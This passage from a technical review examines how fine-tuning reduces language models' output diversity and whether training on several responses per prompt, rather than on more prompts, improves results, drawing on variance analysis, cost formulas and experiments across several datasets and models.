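The finished Think and Instruct models each kept about a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that broader data can delay the loss without changing how much is lost in the end, and that keeping more diversity may require a different training objective. But the Instruct line was built on the Think line's first round of SFT, so the two results are not independent. A model trained from the base on only the broader data might have kept more diversity.

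None of these comparisons isolates the number of responses per prompt. A dataset with one response per prompt, drawn from ten teachers, could be more varied than a dataset with ten responses per prompt from one teacher. The Olmo 3 results suggest that the source of the responses matters, but they don't show whether the number per prompt does.

### Fewer wrong answers or less varied right ones?

For the six tasks with checkable answers, comparing the drop in diversity among all samples ($D_a$) with the drop among correct ones ($D_c$, for problems with at least two) gives an estimate of how much of the loss is real narrowing:

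$$\text{share due to narrowing} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

Karouzos and colleagues report that reduced variety among correct answers made up 83% of the drop in diversity on IFEval, 57 to 64% on the three mathematics tasks, 38% on the programming set MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming set. This share would be zero if fine-tuning removed only wrong answers.

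The averages in their appendix give different shares for some tasks. These are the figures for the finished Instruct model, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Task | All samples, base → Instruct | Correct samples, base → Instruct | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
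| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The same calculation for the finished Think model gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. In every version, most of the IFEval loss was narrowing. IFEval checks only whether a response follows instructions about its form, so responses with very different content can all count as correct, and removing the failures barely changes the total.

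For MBPP, the published 38% implies that most of the lost variety was errors, while the appendix averages imply the opposite. Another measure in the study suggests that correct programs did become less varied. Their average difference in syntax-tree structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and 0.59 in the Think model. The correct programs are reasonably comparable because the base and finished models solve similar shares of MBPP problems within 16 attempts (53 to 58%).

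HumanEval gives a much weaker comparison. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems within 16 attempts, while the finished Instruct model solved 98%. The base model's correct-only diversity therefore comes from at most 23 problems, which are probably among the easiest. If easy problems have less varied solutions, that figure is too low, and the true narrowing is greater than the measured 10%.

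### Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Losing variety hurts a user who draws several attempts and needs only one to be right. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased questions from GSM8K and MATH, then drew 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier in training.

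The Qwen model's pass@8 fell from 76.0% at its best checkpoint to 73.7% at the last, and its pass@2 fell from 56.5% to 54.7%. (The main text gives near-identical best-checkpoint figures for Gemma, so one of the labels may be wrong.) These declines are modest, but the team chose the best sampling temperature in each case, so the declines could be larger at a fixed temperature.

To explain how the two measures can move apart, Dang and colleagues derived a limit on pass@k. Let $\rho$ be the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. For $k$ of two or more, averaged over problems,

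$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\rho)\Big]^{k/2}$$

The limit falls if the average error rate rises or if success becomes more uneven across problems. At $k = 2$, pass@$k$ equals the limit. Suppose that early in training a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@2 is 75%. Later, it has a 95% chance on 60% of the problems and a 10% chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen to 61%, but its pass@2 has fallen to 67%, because a second attempt at a hard problem usually fails too.

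Gemma's results on GSM8K moved in this direction, as it almost always solved or almost always failed a growing number of problems. Its samples also contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, so it was repeating whole solutions as well as final answers.

This pattern can occur even when the training data isn't missing any alternatives. Dang and colleagues reproduced it with a linear classifier on a task where each input has exactly one correct label. After the classifier had separated the training examples, further training kept enlarging its weights and pushed its predictions towards complete certainty. Pass@1 on test examples continued to rise while pass@k fell. A fall in pass@k can therefore come from overconfidence after long training, so on its own it is poor evidence that a dataset needs more responses per prompt.

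In the team's largest run, pass@k did not fall. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for five epochs on about 114,000 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 30 competition problems. The samples contained fewer distinct answers as training went on, but pass@16 and pass@32 still improved, though more slowly.

The results for Olmo 3 are also mixed. Every version that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved about 94 to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts (pass@16), despite large differences in diversity. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, pass@16 fell from 28.5% in the base model to about 19% in both finished assistants. Diversity also affected how much the models gained from majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers. Two models each had about 49% accuracy on MATH algebra, but one model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Voting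 raised that model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

### Can a different way of sampling restore the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models' answers lacked variety because the models reasoned first. To make the models respond directly, they inserted an empty reasoning section before each answer. On GSM8K, the finished model's diversity was almost the same with reasoning (0.051) as without it (0.052), so the reasoning step was not suppressing variety there.

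They conclude that removing the reasoning restored no diversity on any task, but their summarisation results contradict this. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose sharply on both news datasets. However, the summaries got worse, so at least some of the extra diversity probably came from bad writing. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of the model's summaries that the AI judge preferred to the references fell from 98% to 50%.

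Raising the temperature has a similar drawback. When Dang and colleagues sampled their fully trained Gemma model at a temperature of 1.5, its success was more even across problems, but its average accuracy fell. A likely reason, according to *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is that many valid next tokens rank below invalid ones. A higher temperature therefore makes both more likely, and cutting off the lowest-ranked tokens removes valid options along with the errors. This explanation concerns a finished model and does not identify the training data that produced the ranking.

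Dang and colleagues got better results by averaging the final model's weights with those saved after one epoch. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final model and a higher pass@k than the early one. The two original models were trained on the same dataset, so their difference in variety must have come from the length of training, not the choice of responses.

### The earlier dispute over human feedback

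Much of the earlier debate was about which training method caused the loss of diversity. The online essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* described very repetitive output from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and linked it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF.

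In a forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at the AI company Conjecture then compared it with text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. The supervised model tended to choose 97 when asked for a random number, while the RLHF model did not. Other prompts showed no consistent pattern. The researchers suggested that RLHF might preserve variety because it usually penalises moving too far from the starting model, whereas ordinary SFT does not.

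Critics replied that text-davinci-003 was clearly the narrower of the two at writing poetry. One pointed out that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story ends the same way. The Conjecture researchers added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after their post, showed lower entropy after RLHF. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each step of a controlled training process, rather than relying on scattered prompts like these. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as finding that the collapse on creative tasks happens in the reward step.

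The Olmo 3 results make it hard to blame either SFT or DPO in general. SFT caused nearly all of the Think line's loss, while in the Instruct line SFT restored diversity and DPO then removed 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's small effect on the Think model to how little diversity was left to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining diversity in the Think model (about 11%) than in the Instruct model (37%). The two lines also used different preference data, and GPT models judged some of the Instruct pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

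RL appears not to reduce diversity in the RL-Zero models, but this is weak evidence because most of them had changed little in other ways. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50 to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. The version trained with rewards for following instructions is better evidence, because its accuracy on IFEval rose from 45% to 60% and the diversity of its correct responses rose from 0.333 to 0.371. However, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports a systematic loss of diversity when RL rewards only the final answer. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), a shorter workshop paper by Dang's team, found that RL did not recover the pass@k lost during SFT.

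Dang and colleagues also analysed RL mathematically, in a simplified setting with several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random early successes reinforce themselves until the model uses only one good strategy. With the penalty, the method they analysed keeps the good strategies in their original proportions. For example, if SFT has left a model 99 times as likely to use merge sort as quicksort, RL with the penalty would keep that ratio when it rewards both equally. The result without the penalty describes training that continues indefinitely, so it may predict little about a real run. The finished Think model's RL stage had no such penalty, yet its diversity rose by four points.

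## When is another response worth more than another prompt?

A developer with money left for training data can buy new prompts or more responses to existing ones. Amin and colleagues treat this choice as a problem of sampling error. A training set is a random sample, so the average loss on it differs by chance from the expected loss over all prompts and responses. They work out how much of this error comes from sampling prompts and how much from sampling responses, and then which part is cheaper to reduce.

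For the same number of training pairs, new prompts reduce the error more than extra responses do. Extra responses are therefore worth collecting only when they are cheaper than new prompts.

### Splitting the variance in two

For a model with fixed parameters, let $g(x)$ be the average loss over all responses to prompt $x$. The prompt-level variance, $V_x$, is the variance of $g(x)$ across prompts. The response-level variance, $V_{y \mid x}$, is the variance of the loss across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

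Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are factual questions, and the model's loss on them is always 0.10. The other half are the A/B prompts from earlier, and the model has learned the 70/30 split. Its loss on those is 0.36 when the response is A and 1.20 when it is B, which averages 0.61. The variance between the prompt averages, 0.10 and 0.61, is $V_x$ = 0.065. The variance between responses is 0.151 on the A/B prompts and zero on the factual ones, so the average is $V_{y \mid x}$ = 0.075.

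The variance of the training loss follows from the law of total variance. This law splits the variance of any quantity into the variance of its conditional mean and the mean of its conditional variance. Here the condition is the set of $N$ prompts that the developer happened to draw:

- Given the prompts, the expected training loss is the average of $g(x_i)$ over $N$ independent prompts. Its variance is $V_x/N$.
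- The actual loss varies around that average because the responses are random too. Each prompt contributes the mean of $K$ independent losses, which has $1/K$ of the variance of one loss, and averaging over $N$ prompts divides the variance by $N$ again.

Adding the two parts gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat{L}_{\text{multi}}(\theta)] = \frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y \mid x}}{NK}$$

Extra responses shrink only the response term. However many the developer collects, the variance never falls below $V_x/N$.

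Amin and colleagues estimated both variances for Gold, an instruction-following dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before fine-tuning. The response-level variance was 0.751 times the prompt-level variance. Setting $V_x$ = 1 for convenience, a developer who starts with $N$ pairs can double the dataset in two ways:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ prompts, one response each | $N$ | 1.751/$N$ |
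| $N$ prompts, two responses each | $2N$ | 1.376/$N$ |
| $2N$ prompts, one response each | $2N$ | 0.876/$N$ |

Doubling the number of prompts halves both terms of the variance, while doubling the responses per prompt halves only the $V_{y \mid x}$ term. With a fixed total of $T = NK$ pairs, the variance is $(K V_x + V_{y \mid x})/T$, which is lowest at $K = 1$ whenever prompts differ in average loss. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also derives one response per prompt as the best allocation for a different estimate, assuming new prompts cost nothing.

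Adding prompts reduces variance more than adding responses, even when responses are very noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same formula to test scores, with questions in place of prompts and a model's sampled answers in place of training responses. In his example, where the response-level variance is twice the prompt-level variance, sampling a second answer to every question cuts the total variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half.

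### What a fixed budget should buy

Let a prompt cost $C_p$ and each response cost $C_r$. A budget of $M$ then pays for $N = M/(C_p + K C_r)$ prompts with $K$ responses each. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(V_x + \frac{V_{y \mid x}}{K}\right)(C_p + K C_r)$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two of the four terms depend on $K$. The term $V_x C_r K$ grows with $K$, because money spent on responses leaves less for prompts. The term $V_{y \mid x} C_p / K$ shrinks as each prompt's average becomes more precise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

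$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y \mid x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

The square root keeps the recommended numbers modest. If prompts become four times as expensive relative to responses, the best $K$ only doubles.

A developer can't collect 1.4 responses, so the choice between whole numbers needs a stricter test. Going from $K$ to $K+1$ responses reduces the variance when

$$\frac{V_{y \mid x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r} > K(K+1)$$

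For two responses to beat one, the variance ratio must therefore exceed $2C_r/C_p$. Requiring only that $K^*$ exceed 1 sets the threshold at half that level, $C_r/C_p$, which is too lenient. (The main text of the paper misprints this weaker threshold as $C_r/C_r$, but the proof has it right.)

If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the Gold ratio gives these results:

| Responses per prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
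|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance × cost | 19.3 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 19.7 |

For the same budget, three responses per prompt reduce the variance most, by 16% compared with one response. Two responses reduce it by nearly as much, while eight give slightly higher variance than one.

Amin and colleagues estimated the variance ratio for four datasets. The last three columns below follow from their ratios and the whole-number test.

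| Dataset | Variance ratio | Best $K$, prompts 10 times dearer | Best $K$, prompts 100 times dearer | Largest possible cut in variance from extra responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming problems) | 1.102 | 3 | 11 | 52% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 3 | 9 | 43% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions with ratings) | 0.136 | 1 | 4 | 12% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 1 | 4 | 11% |

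At a cost ratio of 10, the square-root formula gives 1.17 for UltraFeedback and 1.10 for Nectar. Both are above 1, so the lenient test favours several responses, but one response per prompt is still better than two for both datasets. A second response would be worthwhile only if prompts cost about 15 times as much as responses for UltraFeedback, or 16 times for Nectar. The last column shows that even free and unlimited responses would reduce the variance only a little for these two datasets if the number of prompts stayed the same.

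The cost ratio depends on who writes the prompts and responses. Amin and colleagues argue that people often have to write, check or license prompts, while a model can generate responses cheaply. But if a company has millions of logged user questions and pays experts to answer them, answers cost more than questions, and by the formula it should buy one answer to each of as many questions as possible. One response per prompt is also the better choice when computing time is the main constraint, because a training pair takes about as long to process whether or not its prompt is new.

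*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) considers the equivalent choice in reinforcement learning, where the model generates several responses to each prompt during training. If every response costs the same and prompts are free, adding prompts also lowers its error bound much more than adding responses per prompt. When processing a prompt has its own cost, the best number of responses per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of prompt cost to response cost, which is faster than a square root. The exact power depends on the form of the bound, and two-thirds arises when the bound adds the standard deviations of the two errors instead of their variances. Both forms lead to far fewer extra responses than the cost ratio alone might suggest.

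### Estimating the variances from a small sample

Neither variance is known in advance, but Amin and colleagues describe a way to estimate both from a small sample. The developer takes 50 to 100 prompts, collects 8 to 16 responses to each, and computes the loss of every response under a reference model. The variance of the loss within each prompt, averaged across prompts, estimates $V_{y \mid x}$.

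The variance of the prompt averages is a natural estimate of $V_x$, but it is too high, because each average still contains some noise from the responses. The correction subtracts this noise:

$$\hat{V}_x = \max\left(0,\; \text{variance of the prompt averages} - \frac{\hat{V}_{y \mid x}}{K_{\text{val}}}\right)$$

Here $K_{\text{val}}$ is the number of responses per prompt in the sample. With the Gold figures and eight responses, the uncorrected estimate would be 1.09 on average when the true value is 1. With two responses it would be 1.38, and the variance ratio would come out at about 0.55 instead of 0.751.

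An estimate from 50 prompts is still rough. If prompt averages follow a bell curve, the standard error of their variance is about 20% with 50 prompts and 14% with 100, and it will be larger if a few prompts have extreme losses. This error has a limited effect because the square root halves small percentage errors, and the variance changes little around the best $K$, as the Gold figures for two, three and four responses show.

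### What the generalisation bounds add

A variance describes typical error. Amin and colleagues also prove limits on how far the training loss can be from the expected loss $L(\theta)$. For a fixed model whose loss always lies between 0 and $B$, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$|L(\theta) - \hat{L}_{\text{multi}}(\theta)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,(V_x + V_{y \mid x}/K)\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{2B\log(2/\delta)}{3N}$$

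This bound comes from Bernstein's inequality, a standard result for averages of independent bounded quantities. Here, each quantity is one prompt's average loss over its $K$ responses. With the Gold ratio, a second response per prompt shrinks the square-root term by 11%, and unlimited responses shrink it by 24%. Doubling the number of prompts shrinks it by 29% and also halves the last term, which extra responses don't change.

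Training chooses the model using the data, so a guarantee for a model fixed in advance does not cover the trained model. A second theorem holds for all parameter settings at once, including the one training selects. It relies mainly on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random plus and minus signs. One part of the bound shrinks with the number of prompts, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and another with the total number of pairs, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{NK}$. A simpler proof that treats each prompt separately would give $1/\sqrt{K}$ for the response part, which adding prompts would not reduce.

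The second theorem supports the idea that responses and prompts reduce different errors, but it probably guarantees nothing useful about an actual 8-billion-parameter model. The response part of its upper limit on the error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/(NK)}$, where $d$ is the effective number of adjustable parameters. Even LoRA usually trains millions of parameters in a model of that size, while Gold has 800 training prompts, or 12,800 pairs at $K = 16$. Unless $d$ is far smaller than the number of trained parameters, the limit exceeds the largest possible loss. Reducing the limit also doesn't prove that the error itself falls.

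Both theorems also require a bounded loss, but cross-entropy has no maximum. Amin and colleagues suggest capping the loss on each token at a value "in the high single digits". A cap of 8 affects only tokens that the model gives a probability below about 0.03%. Such tokens should be rare on average, but they can occur where a response departs from all the continuations that are likely under the model, for example when it starts an algorithm that the model has stopped using.

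### Near-duplicate prompts count as extra responses

The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent draw, but real datasets contain many versions of the same request. If 10,000 prompts are 2,500 tasks in four wordings each, and each prompt has a different response, the dataset resembles one with 2,500 prompts and four responses per prompt.

Amin and colleagues call this implicit multi-response training. For $N$ prompts that fall into $C$ groups of about equal size, with one response per prompt, the variance is approximately

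$$\frac{V_{x^*}}{C} + \frac{V_{y \mid x^*}}{N}$$

where $x^*$ is the underlying task. The response term benefits from all $N$ pairs, but the prompt term depends on the number of distinct tasks. A developer who pays for paraphrases of existing prompts is therefore buying something closer to extra responses than to new prompts.

Miller measured how large this effect can be in test data. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for one of Anthropic's models. Allowing for the shared questions raised it to 1.62, so the test was only as precise as one with about 700 independent questions.

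The calculation also assumes that all wordings of a task have the same distribution of valid responses. Small changes in wording can make this false. In one example from MOSAIC-1K, the paraphrase benchmark described earlier, four prompts ask for a program that counts the ways to climb a staircase. One requires a table of intermediate results, another constant memory, another recursion with stored results, and the last matrix exponentiation. A response that follows one of these prompts would violate another, so the prompts are closer to related tasks than to repeated draws from one task. A model could still learn from them that the problem has several solutions.

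### Where the budget rule can mislead

The rule minimises the variance of a fixed model's loss, while a developer wants a model that performs better after training. Amin and colleagues used a small simulation to test whether the two goals lead to the same $K$. The prompts were random vectors, the responses came from three equally likely clusters, and each prompt cost four times as much as a response. The budget covered 80 prompts with one response each or 33 with eight each. The formula predicted a best $K$ of about 5.3, and the trained networks had the lowest test loss at six to eight responses per prompt.

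The agreement is reasonable, given how little the variance changes near the optimum. But a prediction of 5.3 at that cost ratio implies a response-level variance about seven times the prompt-level variance. The highest variance ratio among the four language datasets was 1.1, so the simulation tested the rule in a case where sampling more responses per prompt is unusually useful.

Loss variance can also miss the kind of variety that mode collapse destroys. Suppose a model correctly gives each of two valid answers a probability of 50%. Its loss is 0.69 for both, so the response-level variance is zero and the rule recommends one response per prompt. Yet the two answers have opposite gradients, and if the model then memorises its training responses, a single response per prompt gives an expected collision ratio of 2. Loss variance can overstate variety too, since a careful and a badly written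 version of the same merge sort can have very different losses. Estimating the variance of gradients instead would be closer to what training uses, but would take more compute.

Some of the variance in the loss has no effect on which model training selects. A request for a story has a higher loss than a request for a boiling point under any good model, because stories are less predictable. This difference raises $V_x$ but is common to all the models being compared. Miller uses the same fact to compare two models on the same questions. If the two models' average scores vary equally from question to question, with a correlation of 0.5 and no sampling noise, comparing them question by question halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, but his formula gives a half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of the difference between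 two models' scores into the same two parts. In training, the shared part affects $V_{y \mid x}$ too, since some valid responses are improbable under every model, so the measured ratio could be too high or too low.

Another problem arises when the extra responses come from a generator that does not match the target. Amin and colleagues show that if the total variation distance between the two is at most $\delta_{TV}$ for every prompt, the expected training loss can be wrong by up to $B\,\delta_{TV}$. This bound does not depend on $N$ or $K$. If the target is 70/30 and the generator produces 90/10, a model that predicts 70/30 has an expected loss of 0.44 on the generated data and 0.61 on the target. Sampling a thousand responses per prompt would estimate the 0.44 more precisely but would not close the gap to 0.61.

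Even a small bias in generated responses can outweigh the benefit of using them. With the Gold ratio and $V_x$ = 1, replacing one human response per prompt with unlimited generated ones reduces variance by at most 0.751/$N$. For 800 prompts, a bias of 0.03 in the average loss adds about as much squared error as this change removes. The tolerable bias shrinks as the dataset grows, so responses of doubtful quality help large datasets least. A developer cannot detect the bias using held-out responses from the same generator, because they share it.

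### Older research on repeated labels

Researchers who pay people to label images and text faced a similar choice long before language models, between labelling new items and getting more labels for the same ones. In *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), items and labels have separate costs, much like prompts and responses. If each labeller is right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. In simulations on 12 datasets, repeated labelling sometimes beat labelling new items even when the items were free. When items had a cost, labelling every item several times could give a considerable advantage.

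Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a different conclusion for cases where items cost nothing and the number of labels is fixed. Their method trains a classifier, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the classifier, and then retrains with more weight on reliable labels. For two-way classification with equally reliable workers, their error bound is lowest with one label per item if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

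One label per item also worked best in their experiments, which used simulated workers on the image sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and real workers' labels on MS-COCO. In one CIFAR-10 test, a fifth of the workers were always right and the others guessed, so only about 28% of labels were correct. One label per image was still best with the new method, but a standard method that judges workers by their agreement with one another improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. The best allocation therefore depended on how well the learning method could combine evidence from different items, which also determines whether single-response training narrows a language model.

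The analogy is limited because these studies treat disagreement as error. A majority vote discards the less common label, whereas multi-response training keeps the less common answer because it may be valid. The 82.5% threshold therefore has no direct equivalent for a prompt with several good responses.

Emotion labelling is a closer comparison, since people can reasonably disagree about what a speaker feels. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a model could predict a panel's votes on a speaker's emotion. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, one additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 nats and the next by 0.221. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed number of labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via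 Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same for quality ratings, where rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Both comparisons held the number of labels equal and counted no extra cost for new items. The variance formula also favours one response per prompt under these conditions.

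## What happened when the number of responses per prompt was varied?

In the most direct test of multi-response training so far, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed set of prompts with between 1 and 16 randomly chosen responses to each. The loss on unseen prompts fell whenever they added responses, but the models' output did not become more varied. The single-response models repeated their training data more often than the others, which could explain much of the difference in loss.

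### A simulation with a known target

In the simulation that tested the budget rule, each prompt was a list of five random numbers and each response was one number. The response equalled a fixed function of the prompt, plus a little noise and one of three offsets (−1.5, 0 or +1.5), which acted as the modes. The researchers trained a small mixture density network, which predicts a weighted set of bell curves and can therefore represent all three answers to a prompt at once.

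They first kept a network's weights fixed and measured how much its average loss varied over 200 random datasets for each setting. The results matched the variance formula, but that formula is an exact identity, so the match says nothing about learning. Training networks on a fixed budget was a more informative test. With prompts four times as expensive as responses, the budget covered these datasets:

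| Responses per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 | 66 | 50 | 40 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| Training pairs | 80 | 132 | 200 | 240 | 264 | 300 | 320 |

Test loss, averaged over eight runs, was lowest at six to eight responses per prompt, close to the predicted 5.3. Dropping at least half of the prompts in favour of extra responses to the rest therefore lowered the loss.

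However, the prediction depends on which network is used to measure the variances. The fixed-weights check used a network with random weights. A network that had learned the task perfectly would have the same average loss on every prompt, because the valid responses are spread in the same way for every prompt. The prompt-level variance would then be zero, and the formula would give the largest possible number of responses per prompt. If the 5.3 also came from an untrained network, measuring the variances later in training could have given a very different number.

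A second simulation used a two-layer transformer (the type of network used in language models), with four-token prompts and six-token responses in three modes. Its results also improved steadily as the number of random responses grew.

### The language-model experiments

For real text, the researchers mainly used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it with LoRA. For each prompt, they drew $K$ responses at random from those in the dataset. The training sets had 800 to 1,600 prompts, and the test sets had 100 to 256 other prompts from the same datasets. All runs on a given dataset had the same number of optimiser steps (updates to the model's weights), and each step used 16 training pairs.

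Reference loss was the main measure. The researchers also sampled 16 responses to each test prompt and calculated three others:

- Coverage is the embedding similarity between a held-out reference and the closest of the 16 samples, averaged over references and prompts.
- Diversity is the average embedding distance between pairs of samples.
- Best-of-16 reward is the highest score that any of the samples received from a reward model, a separate model that rates the quality of responses.

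The fullest results are for Gold, the instruction-following dataset.

| Responses per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference loss (lower is better) | 1.556 | 1.515 | 1.488 | 1.462 | 1.441 |
| Coverage | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Diversity | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.287 |
| Best-of-16 reward | 10.63 | 8.51 | 9.18 | 8.42 | 8.30 |

Reference loss fell by 0.115 in total, so the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to a token in a held-out response rose from 21.1% to 23.7%.

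Amin and colleagues describe the gains as diminishing, in line with their theory. Each doubling of $K$ removes half as much response-level variance as the one before. If the loss followed the same pattern, the first gain of 0.041 would be followed by gains of about 0.021, 0.010 and 0.005. The later gains were actually 0.027, 0.026 and 0.021, so the last doubling helped about four times as much as this pattern implies. The theory concerns the variance of the training loss and does not strictly predict the test loss, but the slow decline suggests that the extra responses did more than average out noise. It may be that 800 pairs are too few for a model to learn a dataset's general style, so any additional text helps.

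The loss also fell each time $K$ increased for six other instruction-tuned models. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest $K$.

| Model | Reduction in loss | Loss, K = 1 | Loss, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.130 | 1.638 | 1.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.123 | 1.595 | 1.472 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.115 | 1.556 | 1.441 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.160 | 1.604 | 1.444 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.138 | 1.550 | 1.412 |
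| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.090 | 1.504 | 1.414 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.071 | 1.363 | 1.292 |

The researchers report no repeated runs or error bars for the language models, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent fall. The seven models share the same 800 training prompts and 100 test prompts, though, so they are not independent tests. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not tuned to follow instructions, also improved, from 1.495 to 1.412.

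Within each family, the smaller models gained more, which is a reason for caution about applying the result to models much larger than 8 billion parameters, although the differences were small. $K$ had a large effect compared with model size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on 16 responses per prompt had a lower loss than the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on one. The two models use the same tokenizer, so their losses are comparable.

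### Do the variance ratios predict the gains?

If extra responses help by reducing response-level variance, they should help most on datasets where that variance is relatively large. The researchers tested this by going from one response per prompt to two on four datasets. The fourth column below shows the share of the training loss's variance that the second response should remove, calculated by applying the formula to the ratios.

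| Dataset | Training prompts | Variance ratio | Variance removed | Loss, K = 1 → 2 | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 800 | 1.102 | 26% | 0.792 → 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold | 800 | 0.751 | 21% | 1.556 → 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 1,600 | 0.136 | 6% | 1.052 → 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar | 1,200 | 0.122 | 5% | 0.909 → 0.893 | 1.8% |

The two datasets with high ratios gained more than the two with low ratios, as predicted. UltraFeedback and Nectar are in the wrong order, but their ratios are so close that the theory predicts almost the same gain for both. With only four datasets, the evidence is weak. If the gains were unrelated to the ratios, the rankings by ratio and by gain would agree at least this well one time in six.

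The theory explains the order of the gains better than their sizes. It predicts that CodeContests would benefit only slightly more than Gold, but the percentage reduction in loss was about four times as large on CodeContests. Most of that reduction came from adding the second response. Going from two to four responses lowered the CodeContests loss by only another 0.013, to 0.699, compared with a drop of 0.027 on Gold.

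The datasets with high ratios also had the fewest training prompts. A model trained on 800 prompts has more to gain from additional text of any kind than one trained on 1,600, so the effect attributed to the ratio may be due to the size of the training set. Using 800 prompts from every dataset would have removed this difference.

### Lower loss without more variety

The diversity of samples did not consistently increase with the number of responses per prompt, although it should if single-response training collapses a model onto one mode. On Gold, diversity rose slightly at $K = 2$ and then fell, ending at 0.287, compared with 0.301 for single-response training. On CodeContests, it was 0.326 with one response, 0.323 with two and 0.330 with four.

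A small fall in diversity could be an improvement if the single-response model was over-dispersed. Checking this requires the diversity of the reference responses, which Amin and colleagues don't report. Gold has 64 candidate responses per prompt, which should be enough to estimate a collision ratio. The results so far show a better fit to the references but no correction of mode collapse.

The tests could also have missed a real change, since a general-purpose embedding doesn't always distinguish responses that use different algorithms. The researchers sampled responses only to unseen prompts, so the results don't show whether the single-response model kept repeating the one response it had seen for each training prompt.

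Coverage on Gold rose from 0.786 to 0.803, so the samples came slightly closer to the references. On CodeContests it stayed flat, at 0.747, 0.746 and 0.745, even though loss fell most on that dataset.

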